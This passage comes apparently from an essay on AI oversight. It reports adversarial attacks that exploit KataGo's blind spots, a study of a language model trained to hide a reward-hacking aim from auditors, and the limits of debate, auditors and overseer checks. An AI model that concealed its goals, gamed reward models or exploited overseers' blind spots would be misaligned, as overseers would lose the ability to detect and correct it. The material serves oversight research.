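Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in 2026 in which one language model defended an answer and another challenged it. The questions came from GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, two collections of difficult academic questions. If the challenges had worked well, answers that survived without revision should have been more accurate than the rest. They were for some pairs of models but not others, and the result also depended on the collection. In two further tests, the researchers instructed the first model to defend a wrong answer, and the challenger rejected most of these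 defences. No people took part, so the simulations do not show how well a human challenger would have done.

### Tasks that nobody can write out

The theorems about interactive proofs and doubly-efficient debate apply to computations that somebody can write out in advance. The verifier may be too slow to run the computation, but it has a description of the steps. Chen and colleagues list as an open problem the case in which the verifier has no such description, which arises when people train an AI to do something they do not know how to do themselves.

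Debate and interactive proofs are often hard to apply to a predictor of human judgements, because nobody can write down the rule behind those judgements. A bank might be able to write its lending policy as a list of small questions for its staff and a rule for combining the answers. A prover could then show that it had followed the rule, and the verifier could check a few of the answers with the staff, as long as the decision was robust. But if the predictor has learned from thousands of past decisions and nobody can say how the staff weigh one consideration against another, the prover has no rule to follow. The verifier can still ask the staff about the whole case, but that is the time-consuming judgement the predictor was supposed to replace.

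Debate in ordinary language does not need a written rule, but without one the theorems no longer guarantee that an honest debater can win. An overseer who wants to rely on an unrefuted answer then has to measure *p*. One way is to count how often an opponent exposes answers that the experimenter knows to be false, as in the tests where a model had to defend a wrong answer. This has the same weakness as planting errors in a predictor's outputs. If the opponent can easily find the flaws in the test answers, the experimenter will measure a high *p*, even though *p* may be close to zero for an argument with a flaw that nobody can locate.

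## Stronger auditors as the standard of comparison

In a debate, a model's opponent is usually about as able as the model, and may be a copy of it. A copy can miss the same flaws the model misses, and it must find any flaw before the debate ends. An *auditor* is a person or system with extra compute, access or time to search for a predictor's errors. A predictor counts as efficient relative to an auditor with specified resources if that auditor could not predict its errors.

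The board game Go is an unusually clear test of what auditors can find. Researchers know roughly how much computing power went into a leading program and into the search for its weaknesses, and anyone who knows the rules can see who won.

### An adversary trained to beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) set out to defeat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo appeared in 2019 and learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates each side's chance of winning, and a search procedure uses the network to explore possible continuations. The more positions it searches before each move, the better it usually plays. The team estimated that with 4,096 positions per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

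They trained a second program, the adversary, against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary had no access to the numbers inside KataGo's network, but it could submit any position and read the output, which amounts to the oracle access described earlier. A program that learns by self-play models its opponent as choosing moves the way it does. The adversary instead consulted KataGo's network whenever its search reached KataGo's turn, so it planned against the moves KataGo was likely to make. It started out playing randomly, trained first against early versions of KataGo, and moved on to stronger ones when it won often enough.

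Training the first adversary took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. The adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by tricking KataGo into passing, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After the team added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

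They trained another adversary against this defended version, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute, and it found a different weakness. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group and then captures it.

| Version of KataGo | Positions searched per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
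|---|---|---|---|
| Defended | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Defended | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Undefended | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Undefended | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Undefended | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search makes KataGo harder to beat but does not remove the weakness. When KataGo searches ten million positions per move, each move takes over an hour on a high-end home computer. The attacker played only 50 games at that setting, so its true win rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 83%.

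The adversary beat KataGo because it was trained solely to exploit KataGo's mistakes. It is otherwise a poor player and loses to human amateurs, so an auditor doesn't have to be better than the predictor at the predictor's own task.

People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it by studying the adversary's games. Without computer help, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since beaten several other leading Go programs in the same way.

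### What the players had missed

Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for practice and analysis since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited these weaknesses before them. A player in 2021 who said they could not anticipate KataGo's mistakes would have been telling the truth, and the reason would almost certainly have been the player's limitations rather than KataGo's reliability.

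The players missed the trick because they didn't know that KataGo misjudges rings, not because they lacked compute or time. The trick doesn't need a computer, and they had had years to find it. Anyone who learned of this weakness could anticipate the error as well as recognise it. Yudkowsky advised all but the best chess players to assume that a strong program makes no mistake they can understand as a mistake. In Go, the same advice would have been right in nearly every game, except when it came to rings, where even novices can learto avoid KataGo's blunder.

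In most of the games it lost, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until late in the game, often until one move before the adversary captured the ring. An overseer who checked only the cases where KataGo's estimate was uncertain would have skipped these games.

A second copy of KataGo would have been little help. Irving and colleagues hoped that a novice could judge a program's move by having two copies of the program play on from it. If neither copy detects the danger to the ring, neither will attack it, and the novice will count a score that confirms the mistake. KataGo's training had the same limitation, because the program played only against opponents that evaluated positions the same way.

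Rings were also rare in those training games. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Go has been un-solved* estimated that they appeared in far fewer than a few tenths of a percent of games, too few for the network to learn a general method of judging them. KataGo's average results were excellent because its training games contained few of the positions it misjudged.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, after an early version of the attack appeared, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with rings. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a KataGo that searched only 32 positions per move. An overseer could have used the rule of three to conclude that this adversary would win at most about 6% of such games.

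Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired KataGo, using about half as much computing power as before. The adversary won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, still by capturing rings. The 50 clean games had measured only how well KataGo resisted one known attack, so they put no upper limit on how often it would lose to an auditor that had adapted to the repair.

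Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three kinds of defence. The first was KataGo's training on games that started from rings, which its developers had kept expanding. A new adversary won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 positions per move and, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, 27% at 65,536. The developers added its positions to the training. Another adversary then used a bigger and more oblong ring to win 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 positions per move.

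The team also found an attack that doesn't use rings, training its adversary with 6% of the compute used to train KataGo. In this "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, as if it could then take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. This adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 network searching 512 positions per move. In a comment under *Beyond the Board*, a post about the research, KataGo's main developer, David Wu, reported that the network's raw predictions in these positions did not change when he changed the repetition rule. That rule affects the result in fewer than one position in a thousand, and his best guess was that the network had learned to ignore it.

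For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo to beat the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. The final KataGo beat the adversaries from all the earlier rounds. But the last adversary, trained with 26% of KataGo's compute, won 42% of games against it even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. A separate adversary, which had never played the intermediate versions and was trained with less than 5% of KataGo's compute, won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% at 4,096.

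In three of the nine rounds, the adversary did rather badly against the version of KataGo it was training to beat. An overseer who had stopped after one of those rounds might have thought the repairs had worked. But the adversary from the ninth round could beat every earlier version of KataGo, even when KataGo searched many positions. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the three versions were no more robust than the final one, and that they had done well because their adversaries got stuck on poor strategies during training.

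The third defence was a different kind of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up information about the board from small neighbourhoods and so might have trouble with a large ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached the level of top human players but lost 78% of games to an adversary that captured rings.

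Wu thinks these repairs fail because there are far too many kinds of ring. Rings differ in size, in whether they enclose a secure space, in how many empty points they touch and in the state of the groups around them. Ten such features with two possible values each would already give 1,024 kinds. KataGo does not apply what it learns about one kind to enough of the others. An adversary needs only one kind that works and gains little by finding more, so one successful audit may reveal only a small part of the problem.

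*Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of guaranteed defences, describes the same cycle in attacks on machine-learning systems in general, not only in Go. Researchers defend against a known attack, somebody finds another, and researchers develop a new defence.

Tseng and colleagues tested KataGo's networks only up to May 2024. KataGo has since released transformer-based networks. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports in *Transformers are here* that these networks misread complicated fights less often. That claim is about ordinary games, and the vision transformer experiment gives no reason to assume that a new architecture removes the weakness. Testing this would require training new adversaries against the new networks.

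### Auditors who can look inside a model

KataGo's adversary could only query the network. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) studied what human auditors can find with more access. The researchers, mostly at Anthropic, gave a language model the secret aim of getting high scores from reward models, even where those scores were mistaken. They trained it on documents describing 52 invented flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and then rewarded it for exploiting most of them. They also trained it not to reveal the aim when asked.

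Four teams who did not know the aim had three days to investigate the model. Three teams could inspect its internal state and search its training data, and all three discovered the aim. The fourth could only question the model and read its answers, and did not find the aim. The successful teams probed the model's behaviour, searched the training data for suspicious material, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into components that people can often interpret.

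Four teams are too few to show how much of the difference was due to access, since the teams also differed in skill and approach. They also knew they were in an exercise, so they had more reason to keep looking than an overseer who suspects nothing. Still, the result fits the theory. An aim that shows up in an occasional odd recipe is hard to infer from conversations, but a document that describes it is easy to understand once somebody finds it.

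Human teams are expensive, so Anthropic built an AI agent to do the same job. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken et al., 2025) reports that the agent identified the hidden aim in 13% of its investigations. When another agent combined the findings of many investigations, the rate rose to 42%.

At these detection rates, a clean report from the agent would have proved little. Suppose the agent never reports a hidden aim that isn't there, and an overseer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has one of this kind. That probability falls only to about 47% if one investigation finds nothing, and to about 37% if the combined investigations find nothing. A positive report is much more useful because people can judge whether its evidence is convincing.

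*AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as a secret political loyalty. An auditing agent tried to identify each one with different sets of tools. Some tools that produced useful evidence when tested alone did little to improve the agent's success. The agent also found planted behaviours more easily in models that had learned them from documents than in models that had learned them from examples of the behaviour.

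The last result is a reason to be cautious about detection rates, because the model in the four-team exercise had also learned its aim partly from documents. Auditors who are good at finding flaws that researchers planted this way may be much worse at finding flaws that arise by accident in ordinary training, which leaves no documents describing them.

### Epistemic dominance

An ideal auditor would know everything relevant that the predictor knows. In the SmartVault example, it would know about any tampering that the video model represents internally. Christiano tried to define such an auditor in *Towards formalizing universality* (2019).

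Better information sometimes makes an estimate less accurate. Someone who learns that a borrower has a steady job will rightly lower their estimate of the risk of default, but the borrower may default anyway. No auditor could therefore meet a definition of "stronger" that required its estimate of every quantity to be more accurate than the predictor's.

Christiano instead defines a relation between three sets of beliefs. Let 𝔼¹ stand for the auditor's expectations, 𝔼² for the predictor's, and 𝔼 for those of a judge who is deciding whom to trust. Let *X* be any quantity with a limited range, and let Φ be any simple fact about what the auditor and the predictor believe. The auditor *epistemically dominates* the predictor, from the judge's point of view, if for every *X* and Φ

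𝔼[*X* | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[*X*] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

The left side is the judge's estimate of *X* after learning Φ. The right side is what the judge, having learned the same fact, expects the auditor's estimate to be. The condition requires the two to be equal.

For example, let *X* be the share of a bank's new loans that will default. Suppose the judge learns that the auditor expects 8% and the predictor expects 3%. If the auditor dominates the predictor, the judge's own estimate must also be 8%. A judge who would compromise on 6% thinks the predictor has information the auditor lacks, so the auditor does not dominate the predictor.

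The condition closely resembles epistemic efficiency. Subtracting one side from the other shows that it requires the judge's expectation of *X* − 𝔼¹[*X*], the auditor's error with its sign reversed, to be zero. An auditor who dominates a predictor is therefore efficient relative to the judge, and stays efficient however much the judge learns about what the auditor and the predictor believe.

#### What the predictor believes

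The judge finds out what the auditor believes by asking it. This would not work for a predictor that might conceal what it knows, so Christiano requires the auditor to compete with every belief that someone could reasonably attribute to the predictor's computation. For instance, someone might infer from a chess program's moves that it expects Black to win. Christiano admits he cannot say exactly which attributions are reasonable. The main requirement is that the method of interpretation must not do the difficult computation itself. For example, it would be unreasonable to credit a program that answers "yes" to everything with knowing every true theorem it is asked about.

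No single auditor could dominate every possible predictor, because somebody could always build a more sophisticated predictor. Christiano therefore considers auditors whose resources grow with the predictor's. He calls such a family of auditors *ascription universal* if each predictor has an auditor in the family that dominates it. He is mainly interested in families where the auditor needs only slightly more power than the predictor. In practice, the auditor might also get to inspect the predictor and its training, as three of the four human teams did.

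#### Why the judge's own beliefs come in

Christiano made the definition relative to a judge because a neutral definition would require defining knowledge or justified belief, and he saw no satisfactory way to do that. Two programs can produce the same answer and deserve different amounts of trust. If one works out an estimate and the other contains the same number as a lucky guess, a sensible judge will trust only the first.

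He also argues that the relative definition gives people what they need from an auditor. Suppose a predictor forms a plan to trick its auditor. If the auditor dominates the predictor from our point of view, we do not expect the plan to succeed. This is weaker than knowing that it will fail, but Christiano thinks it would remove the original reason for concern. He adds that someone who examines many predictors may still find one that can trick the auditor. The SmartVault creates this danger by searching for attractive plans, so he proposes requiring the auditor to dominate the whole search process rather than each plan separately.

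A drawback of the definition is that people with different knowledge will disagree about which auditors qualify. An auditor fails the condition if the judge knows any fact that the auditor doesn't. For example, a person who has looked inside Yudkowsky's tenth barrel will not adopt the estimate of an auditor who has seen only the labels on the other nine. Similarly, Christiano notes that Google's engineers might believe that their AI serves its users well while a user with different beliefs disagrees.

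A judge's ignorance causes the opposite problem. A strong Go player in 2021 who heard that KataGo gave White a 99% chance of winning and an amateur gave White 10% would almost certainly have accepted KataGo's estimate, even if White's position depended on a doomed ring. The full condition is harder to satisfy than this, because it covers every simple fact about KataGo's beliefs. The player might have changed their mind after hearing that KataGo's estimate would collapse a few moves later. But somebody would have had to find that fact first, and KataGo's users had not found it in years of looking at its estimates.

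Christiano presented the definition as preliminary. He thought that even a debate with perfect debaters would probably need additional safeguards to meet it, and that none of the practical systems he listed was likely to do so without further ideas.

### Who certifies the auditor?

When an auditor reports an error, others can usually confirm it without trusting the auditor. For example, when an adversary captures a ring of KataGo's stones, anyone can see that the stones are gone from the board. But when an auditor finds no errors, the predictor may be reliable or the auditor may have missed its errors. The same uncertainty applies to a stronger auditor brought in to check the first.

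Planted flaws, as in the exercise with four teams, can give part of the answer, but KataGo's repairs show that the remaining flaws may be of a kind nobody has thought to plant.

Another approach is to stop auditing at a fixed budget. A developer might claim only that no auditor has broken the system with less than, say, a tenth of its training compute. Others can test this claim, and it may be enough if an attacker has little to gain. But it depends on current methods of attack, and a cleverer auditor may succeed with the same budget. For example, the adversary that started afresh used less than 5% of KataGo's compute to beat a version that had survived earlier attacks.

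#### Small steps in capability

A chain of auditors might be safer if each one were only slightly weaker than the system it checks. People would check a modest model, use it to check a somewhat stronger one, and so on up to the system they want to use. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies when this works. It treats each check as a game between an overseer and a stronger system, and rates both on the Elo scale from chess. On that scale, a player rated 400 points below an opponent wins about one game in eleven.

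The benefit of splitting a large gap into smaller steps depends on whether the game favours the overseer. Suppose the final system is 400 Elo points stronger than the first trusted overseer, the steps are equal, and every check must succeed. The table shows the probability, calculated from the Elo formula, that the whole chain succeeds in a fair game and in one whose rules give the overseer a 400-point advantage.

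| Number of steps | Fair game | Game that favours the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 57.7% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 52.0% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 30.6% |

In a fair game, extra steps only add chances to fail. When the game favours the overseer, two steps are better than one because each check becomes much easier. Even then, a long chain is worse than no chain.

Engels and colleagues estimated the ratings from games between language models. They measured a model's skill at oversight separately from its general ability because the two do not always rise together. For a gap of 400 points in general ability, the best chain's probability of success was 51.7% in debate, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10.0% in finding a hidden flaw in code and 9.4% in a war game. These probabilities fell further when the final system was stronger.

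These figures come from simple games and a model of how skill grows, so they are weak evidence about the chance of success in any real project. They also depend on the assumption that a model is trustworthy once it passes its check. If a model that should have failed passes, it becomes the auditor at the next step, and its reports may be worthless. The chain replaces an unlimited demand for stronger auditors with a series of separate checks whose success rates people can try to measure, but it does not end the regress.

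### Proofs that a machine can check

In mathematics, the chain of auditors can sometimes end with a checker much simpler than the system it checks. A proof assistant such as Lean lets people or AI systems write a mathematical statement and its proof in complete detail. A small program called the kernel then tests whether every step follows from the rules of logic. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how they found it.

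The kernel's detection rate for invalid steps is as close to 1 as any method's. The kernel can still contain bugs, but it is short enough for specialists to read, and other people can write independent checkers and compare the results. Users also have to confirm that the author did not add extra assumptions or leave a gap that Lean accepts with a warning. These checks are routine and don't require anyone to outwit the system that wrote the proof or know where it tends to go wrong.

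In debate, one side could win with a long argument whose flaw neither debater can find. A formal proof rules this out because its author must supply every step. But nobody knows how to write proofs for many true statements or for most practical advice.

Suppose an AI company published several hundred mathematical manuscripts written by one of its models, and only some of them came with Lean proofs. Readers would have to find any errors in the rest by following the arguments themselves, so they would catch errors at the rate human reviewers do. If mathematicians reported no mistakes in the first few days, this would be very weak evidence that there were none, since hardly anybody could have read more than a few of the papers.

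#### What the checker leaves to people

Lean's kernel checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement, but not whether that statement means what the author's accompanying text claims. For example, subtraction of natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) in Lean never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Lean will therefore accept a proof that there are two different natural numbers whose difference is zero. The proof is valid, but a reader who assumes ordinary subtraction will think Lean has confirmed something false.

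A theorem can also be true merely because its assumptions contradict one another, in which case it applies to nothing and any conclusion follows. For example, a mathematician trying to prove a result about a certain kind of equation might write conditions that no equation satisfies. The proof would be valid but would establish nothing about the equations the mathematician had in mind.

People therefore still have to compare the formal statement, and every definition it uses, with the intended claim. This is usually far less work than checking the proof, which may be hundreds of times longer. But it requires someone who understands both the subject and the formal language, and that person can make mistakes. If the model that wrote the proof also translated the claim into Lean, the same misunderstanding could affect both the translation and the proof.

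The formula for clean checks applies here too. Suppose 300 of the company's manuscripts had formal proofs, and an expert compared 60 randomly chosen formal statements with the claims in the text and found no mismatch. If the expert would notice every mismatch, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 5%, or about 15 of the 300 manuscripts. If the expert would notice only half, the limit doubles to 10%, or about 30. A proof checker leaves much less of the work to human judgement, but the detection rate still matters for the rest.

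For a predictor of human judgements, that part may be nearly everything. An engineer could prove that the SmartVault's software never sends the command to unlock the back door while the alarm is on. But to prove that the diamond is safe, the engineer would need a formal description of the building, the sensors and every way of stealing a diamond. A thief might still use a method that the description leaves out.

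## When to defer to a predictor under each explanation

The explanation may not matter to an overseer who has searched for errors and found none. Whether the predictor is reliable or they are simply bad at checking it, they have no better estimate to act on than the predictor's.

Under the definition of epistemic efficiency, this argument looks like a proof. If the overseer expects the predictor's error to be zero, for whatever reason, their own expectation of the truth must equal the predictor's estimate.

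The argument for deferring is good enough for a single low-stakes choice that is easy to reverse. Suppose a writer can't decide between two opening paragraphs, and a predictor estimates that 60% of readers will find the second one clearer. The writer can use the second and change it next week if readers complain. Checking whether the predictor is reliable would take more effort than fixing a wrong choice.

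However, the argument relies on the weak premise that an overseer who fails to find errors expects an error of zero. An overseer who knows that they miss most errors can improve on the predictor's estimate by making it less confident.

### When the explanation changes the decision

In the earlier Bayesian calculation, overseers found no errors in 200 items from a predictor that had seemed equally likely to err on 1 item in 1,000 or 1 in 20. An overseer who notices every error should now put the chance that the next item is wrong at 0.1%, while one who notices 1 error in 50 should put it at 2.3%.

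Suppose the predictor reports a 99.9% chance that a plan is safe. The first overseer agrees, while the second should think the chance is 97.7%. The difference hardly matters for most purposes. But if a safe plan gains 1 unit and an unsafe one permanently loses 200, the plan is worth carrying out only if the chance that it is unsafe is below about 0.5%. The plan gains 0.8 units on average by the first overseer's estimate and loses 3.6 by the second's, so the second overseer should refuse it even though they can find nothing wrong with it.

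Developers can build this kind of caution into a system that makes many decisions. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, let an AI agent propose several actions alongside a safe default, such as doing nothing. A group of weaker overseers scores every action, and the method adds up how far their scores for an action differ from their scores for the default. It then picks the action with the highest value of

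*U* − *λ*Δ

where *U* is the agent's own rating of the action, Δ is the total difference in the overseers' scores, and *λ* sets how cautious the system is. If an action causes harm, *λ* goes up, and if it doesn't, *λ* goes down slightly. Overman and Bayati prove that the average recorded loss eventually settles at or below a target the user chooses, even if an adversary picks the situations, as long as enough caution makes the system safe. On a modified version of the coding test SWE-bench, weaker overseers kept a stronger, deliberately hostile agent close to the target.

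This method suits an overseer who sees the harm after it happens. If they notice only a tenth of harmful outcomes and set a target harm rate of 1%, the recorded rate can stay at 1% while the true rate is 10%. The method also becomes more cautious only after a loss, so it offers little protection against an irreversible first mistake.

Adversaries can turn a rare error into a common one. Suppose a bank's predictor misjudges 1 loan application in 1,000, and the manager can't tell which. The bank loses little on ordinary applicants. But a gang that works out what the misjudged applications have in common can submit only applications of that kind, much as the adversary trained against KataGo steered every game towards a ring. The manager's failure to find the pattern doesn't protect the bank, which needs a predictor that is reliable relative to a class of observers that includes the gang.

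The explanation also affects how much to spend on further checks. Suppose a company would gain $1 million by adopting a reliable predictor and lose $2 million by adopting an unreliable one. The overseer notices 1 in 10 of the predictor's errors, and after 200 clean checks thinks the predictor is 73% likely to be reliable. Adopting it would then gain the company $190,000 on average. If an audit could determine whether the predictor is reliable, the company would adopt it only if it passed, and would gain $730,000 on average before paying for the audit. The company should therefore pay up to $540,000 for the audit.

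For an overseer who notices every error, the same audit would be worth less than $100, because a bad surprise is so unlikely. An overseer who asks only whether they have a better estimate today would miss this difference in the audit's value. The audit is worth nothing if the auditor shares the overseer's blind spots.

### Choosing the top-rated plan

Searching among many options makes the problem worse. Suppose a system generates a million plans and a predictor rates each by how strongly a human would approve of it on reflection. Ten of the plans are disasters, and the predictor wrongly rates those ten above all the others.

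An overseer who would recognise any disaster checks 200 plans at random. The chance that the sample contains none of the ten disastrous plans is about 99.8%. If it contains none, the overseer uses the rule of three and correctly concludes that the error rate is below 1.5%. The true rate is 0.001%, but the system then carries out the top-rated plan, which is certain to be a disaster.

The overseer would have to check about 259,000 plans at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten disastrous plans. Checking the plan that the system is about to carry out would work much better. But if the overseer rejects it, the system moves to the next one, and all ten disasters come up before any good plan. An overseer who notices 90% of disasters has only a 35% chance of rejecting all ten. Even one who notices 99% lets a disaster through about one time in ten. The detection rate may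 also be unusually low for these plans, because a plan can reach the top of a ranking by fooling people, as in the SmartVault.

A milder bias appears even when none of the plans is a disaster. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) explains that optimisation can systematically favour options that a model overrates, even if the model is highly accurate, so the chosen option looks much better than it is. Smith and Winkler called this the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. Suppose a million plans are equally good and the predictor's ratings have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. The top plan's rating will be about 24 points too high on average, compared with about 8 points if there are only ten plans.

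An overseer who knows about this bias can anticipate it before seeing any plans. The predictor may therefore be efficient relative to the overseer on plans in general but not on the plan that the search selects. A predictor can avoid the bias by moderating its extreme ratings in advance, but only if it can estimate its own errors well. In *Goodhart's Curse*, Yudkowsky gives that name to the general problem that optimising an imperfect measure of what people value favours cases where the measure is too high.

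*Valuing Winners* (2026) describes two ways to measure the damage. One compares the winner's estimate with the true value of the best option, and the other compares it with the winner's own true value. Suppose the winning plan has a rating of 95 and a true value of −1,000, while the best available plan has a true value of 90. The first comparison gives a gap of 5, and the second gives 1,095. An overseer who will bear the consequences of the chosen plan should care about the second.

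A second predictor might not reveal the problem. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) proves that models fitted separately can agree closely about a policy's benefit when the policy has none. Their agreement would reassure an overseer who had no other way to judge the policy.

If the overseer can't rule out the limitation explanation, they can make the search less aggressive. One option, called quantilizing, is to choose at random from the best-rated 1% of plans. That group contains 10,000 plans, so the chance of picking one of the ten disasters is 0.1% rather than 100%. The overseer gives up some quality, since an average plan in the top 1% is probably worse than the best genuine one. *Beating the Winner's Curse* suggests a different compromise, accepting a lower predicted benefit in return for a better chance that a later evaluation will confirm an improvement.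 This is attractive when the overseer can observe results but can't find flaws in plans beforehand.

### What philosophers mean by deference

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes a philosophical account of deference called the "pre-emption thesis", on which a trusted authority's word replaces your own weighing of the evidence instead of adding to it. According to the paper, people base their trust in machines mostly on experience. For example, someone whose coffee machine works only half the time won't trust it much. But a coffee machine's failures are easy to notice. If a user can't notice a predictor's errors, experience will lead them to trust it as much as one that makes none.

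*Deference Done Right* explains that the "experts" in this literature include other people, objective chances and a person's own future opinions. The simplest rule, called *Reflection*, is to adopt an expert's probabilities once you learn what they are. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) shows that Reflection fails for "modest" experts, who are unsure of their own expertise. Suppose the best forecaster in a room thinks there is a 70% chance that she is the best. If you take it as given that she is, you are certain of something she doubts, so you cannot adopt all her probabilities.

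A popular repair, *New Reflection*, is to adopt the opinions the expert would have after learning that they were the expert. Dorst and colleagues show that this is too weak. Suppose either A or B is true, and the expert gives the true one a probability of only 20%. Someone who thinks A and B equally likely can satisfy New Reflection, but if they let this expert place an even bet for them, they will always lose.

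Dorst and colleagues propose that you defer to an expert when, for any decision, you would rather let the expert's probabilities decide than use your own. They compare this to giving someone power of attorney. They prove that it is equivalent to a condition called *Total Trust*. For every quantity *X* and every number *t*,

𝔼[*X* | the expert's estimate of *X* is at least *t*] ≥ *t*

where 𝔼 stands for your expectation. If you learn that the expert's estimate is above some level, yours should be above it too.

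Total Trust is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than yours by every measure of accuracy on which people expect their own estimates to score best. Dorst and colleagues prove this for one quantity at a time. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) considers what properties a measure would need to cover all of an expert's estimates at once.

The overseer who notices 1 error in 50 doesn't totally trust the predictor, because Total Trust requires accepting its decision in both of the following cases. The overseer would let it decide an even bet on whether the plan is safe, but not whether to carry out the plan that might lose 200 units. The predictor's estimate of that plan's value is 0.8, and the overseer's estimate after hearing this is −3.6.

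Trust can also be limited to certain subjects. Dorst and colleagues point out that you might defer to a weather forecaster about rain but not about whether to throw out old bananas. An overseer could trust a predictor's judgments about whether paragraphs are clear but check its medical advice themselves.

You can have Total Trust in an expert even if you can anticipate the expert's errors. In another example from the same paper, you think A and B are equally likely. If A is true, the expert gives A a probability of 90%, and if B is true, the expert gives B 80%. You should let this expert decide any bet for you. Yet whenever you hear "90% for A", you know A is true and the estimate is too low. If you can learn the estimate before deciding, you do even better by correcting it.

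Total Trust also doesn't require the reliability explanation to be true. It depends on how the overseer judges the predictor compared with themselves, so a Go player in 2021 might have satisfied it for KataGo's estimates and still been wrong about rings. But failing to find errors isn't enough to satisfy it. The overseer must expect the predictor's decisions to be at least as good as their own, whatever the stakes. An overseer who knows they would miss most errors can rarely expect that from their own checks alone, without other evidence that the predictor is reliable.

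### Predictors that notice their own uncertainty

Christiano's case for predicting human judgement depends less on the overseer's ability to find errors. He argued that a predictor doesn't need to get a strange new case right the first time, as long as it detects its own uncertainty and refers the case to a human. It might be uncertain because several explanations of past judgements now give different answers, or because two familiar patterns conflict.

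Christiano also thought that the worst errors would be easy to avoid. Yudkowsky had worried that a predictor might learn that people approve whatever maximises some measure of value, and then predict that they would approve a plan that killed them. Christiano replied that people have already discussed this kind of error at length and will discuss it more. If someone says that an action would be a catastrophic mistake, the predictor only has to infer that they won't choose it, which is much easier than modelling a person as a rational agent with goals. He added that a predictor relying on a simple theory of maximisation would also fail on ordinary human decisions, long before it reached a dangerous one.

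This is a strong argument about errors that people can describe. The developer can also test the predictor without relying on the overseer to spot mistakes. If the target is what a human would say, the developer can take a random sample of cases in which the predictor gave an objection less than a 1% chance, ask a human about each, and check whether the human objects more than 1% of the time. The test is slow when a human sees only ten decisions in a million, since collecting 300 answers would take about 30 million decisions.

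The argument is weaker when a system searches for plans with high predicted approval. Yudkowsky imagined such a search finding a plan that a person would mistakenly approve and that would kill them. The predictor would be right about the person's answer and might have no uncertainty to report. Christiano accepted that a classifier of objectionable instructions might fail if a system optimised its plans to get past it, but he thought nobody should build such a system.

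Yudkowsky raises a different difficulty in his reply about a remark that a human makes once in 100 rounds. Each prediction can be reasonable even though the series is disastrous. Suppose the human makes the remark exactly once and is equally likely to make it in any round. The chance is 1% in the first round. As long as the human hasn't made it yet, the chance rises to 2% in round 51, 5% in round 81, 50% in round 99 and 100% in the last round.

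A predictor that remembers the earlier rounds, and asks the human whenever the chance reaches 5%, will ask by round 81. One that considers each round separately will put the chance at 1% every time, so it will never ask. If it also always acts on the most likely response, it will leave out the remark in all 100 rounds. Christiano's argument therefore works here only if the predictor can recognise that its uncertainty is growing. In Yudkowsky's other version, where there is no final round and things only get slowly worse, the uncertainty may never rise above the threshold.

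Yudkowsky gave a related example in which a human checks an AI's work from ten different angles. If the human has an independent 30% chance of catching a fault at each check, they will catch it at least once 97% of the time. But a predictor that always acts on the most likely response will predict a miss at every check and never correct the fault. Yudkowsky thought this exact case unlikely, because a human's misses tend to be correlated. He was more worried about small differences that add up.

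Sampling the predicted response from the predictor's own probabilities, instead of always taking the most likely one, partly fixes this. The simulated human then catches the fault 97% of the time, just like the real one. But if the predictor gives the remark a 1% chance in each round, there is still a 37% chance that the remark never comes up in 100 rounds, which is far too high if leaving it out every time is a catastrophe.

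Random consultations probably won't reveal the problem either. If a human answers ten rounds out of a million, the chance that any of the ten contains the remark is only about 10%. Even if one does, that wouldn't show that the predictor was wrong to give the remark a 1% chance, since such remarks should sometimes occur. The overseer would have to compare how often the remark appears in whole series of 100 rounds answered by a real human and in whole series answered by predictions.

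### What each standard's silence supports

Overseers who want more evidence than their own failure to find errors can use a critic, a debate or an auditor. These methods require very different amounts of resources, and finding no errors supports a different conclusion with each.

| Standard | Main cost | What finding no errors supports |
|---|---|---|
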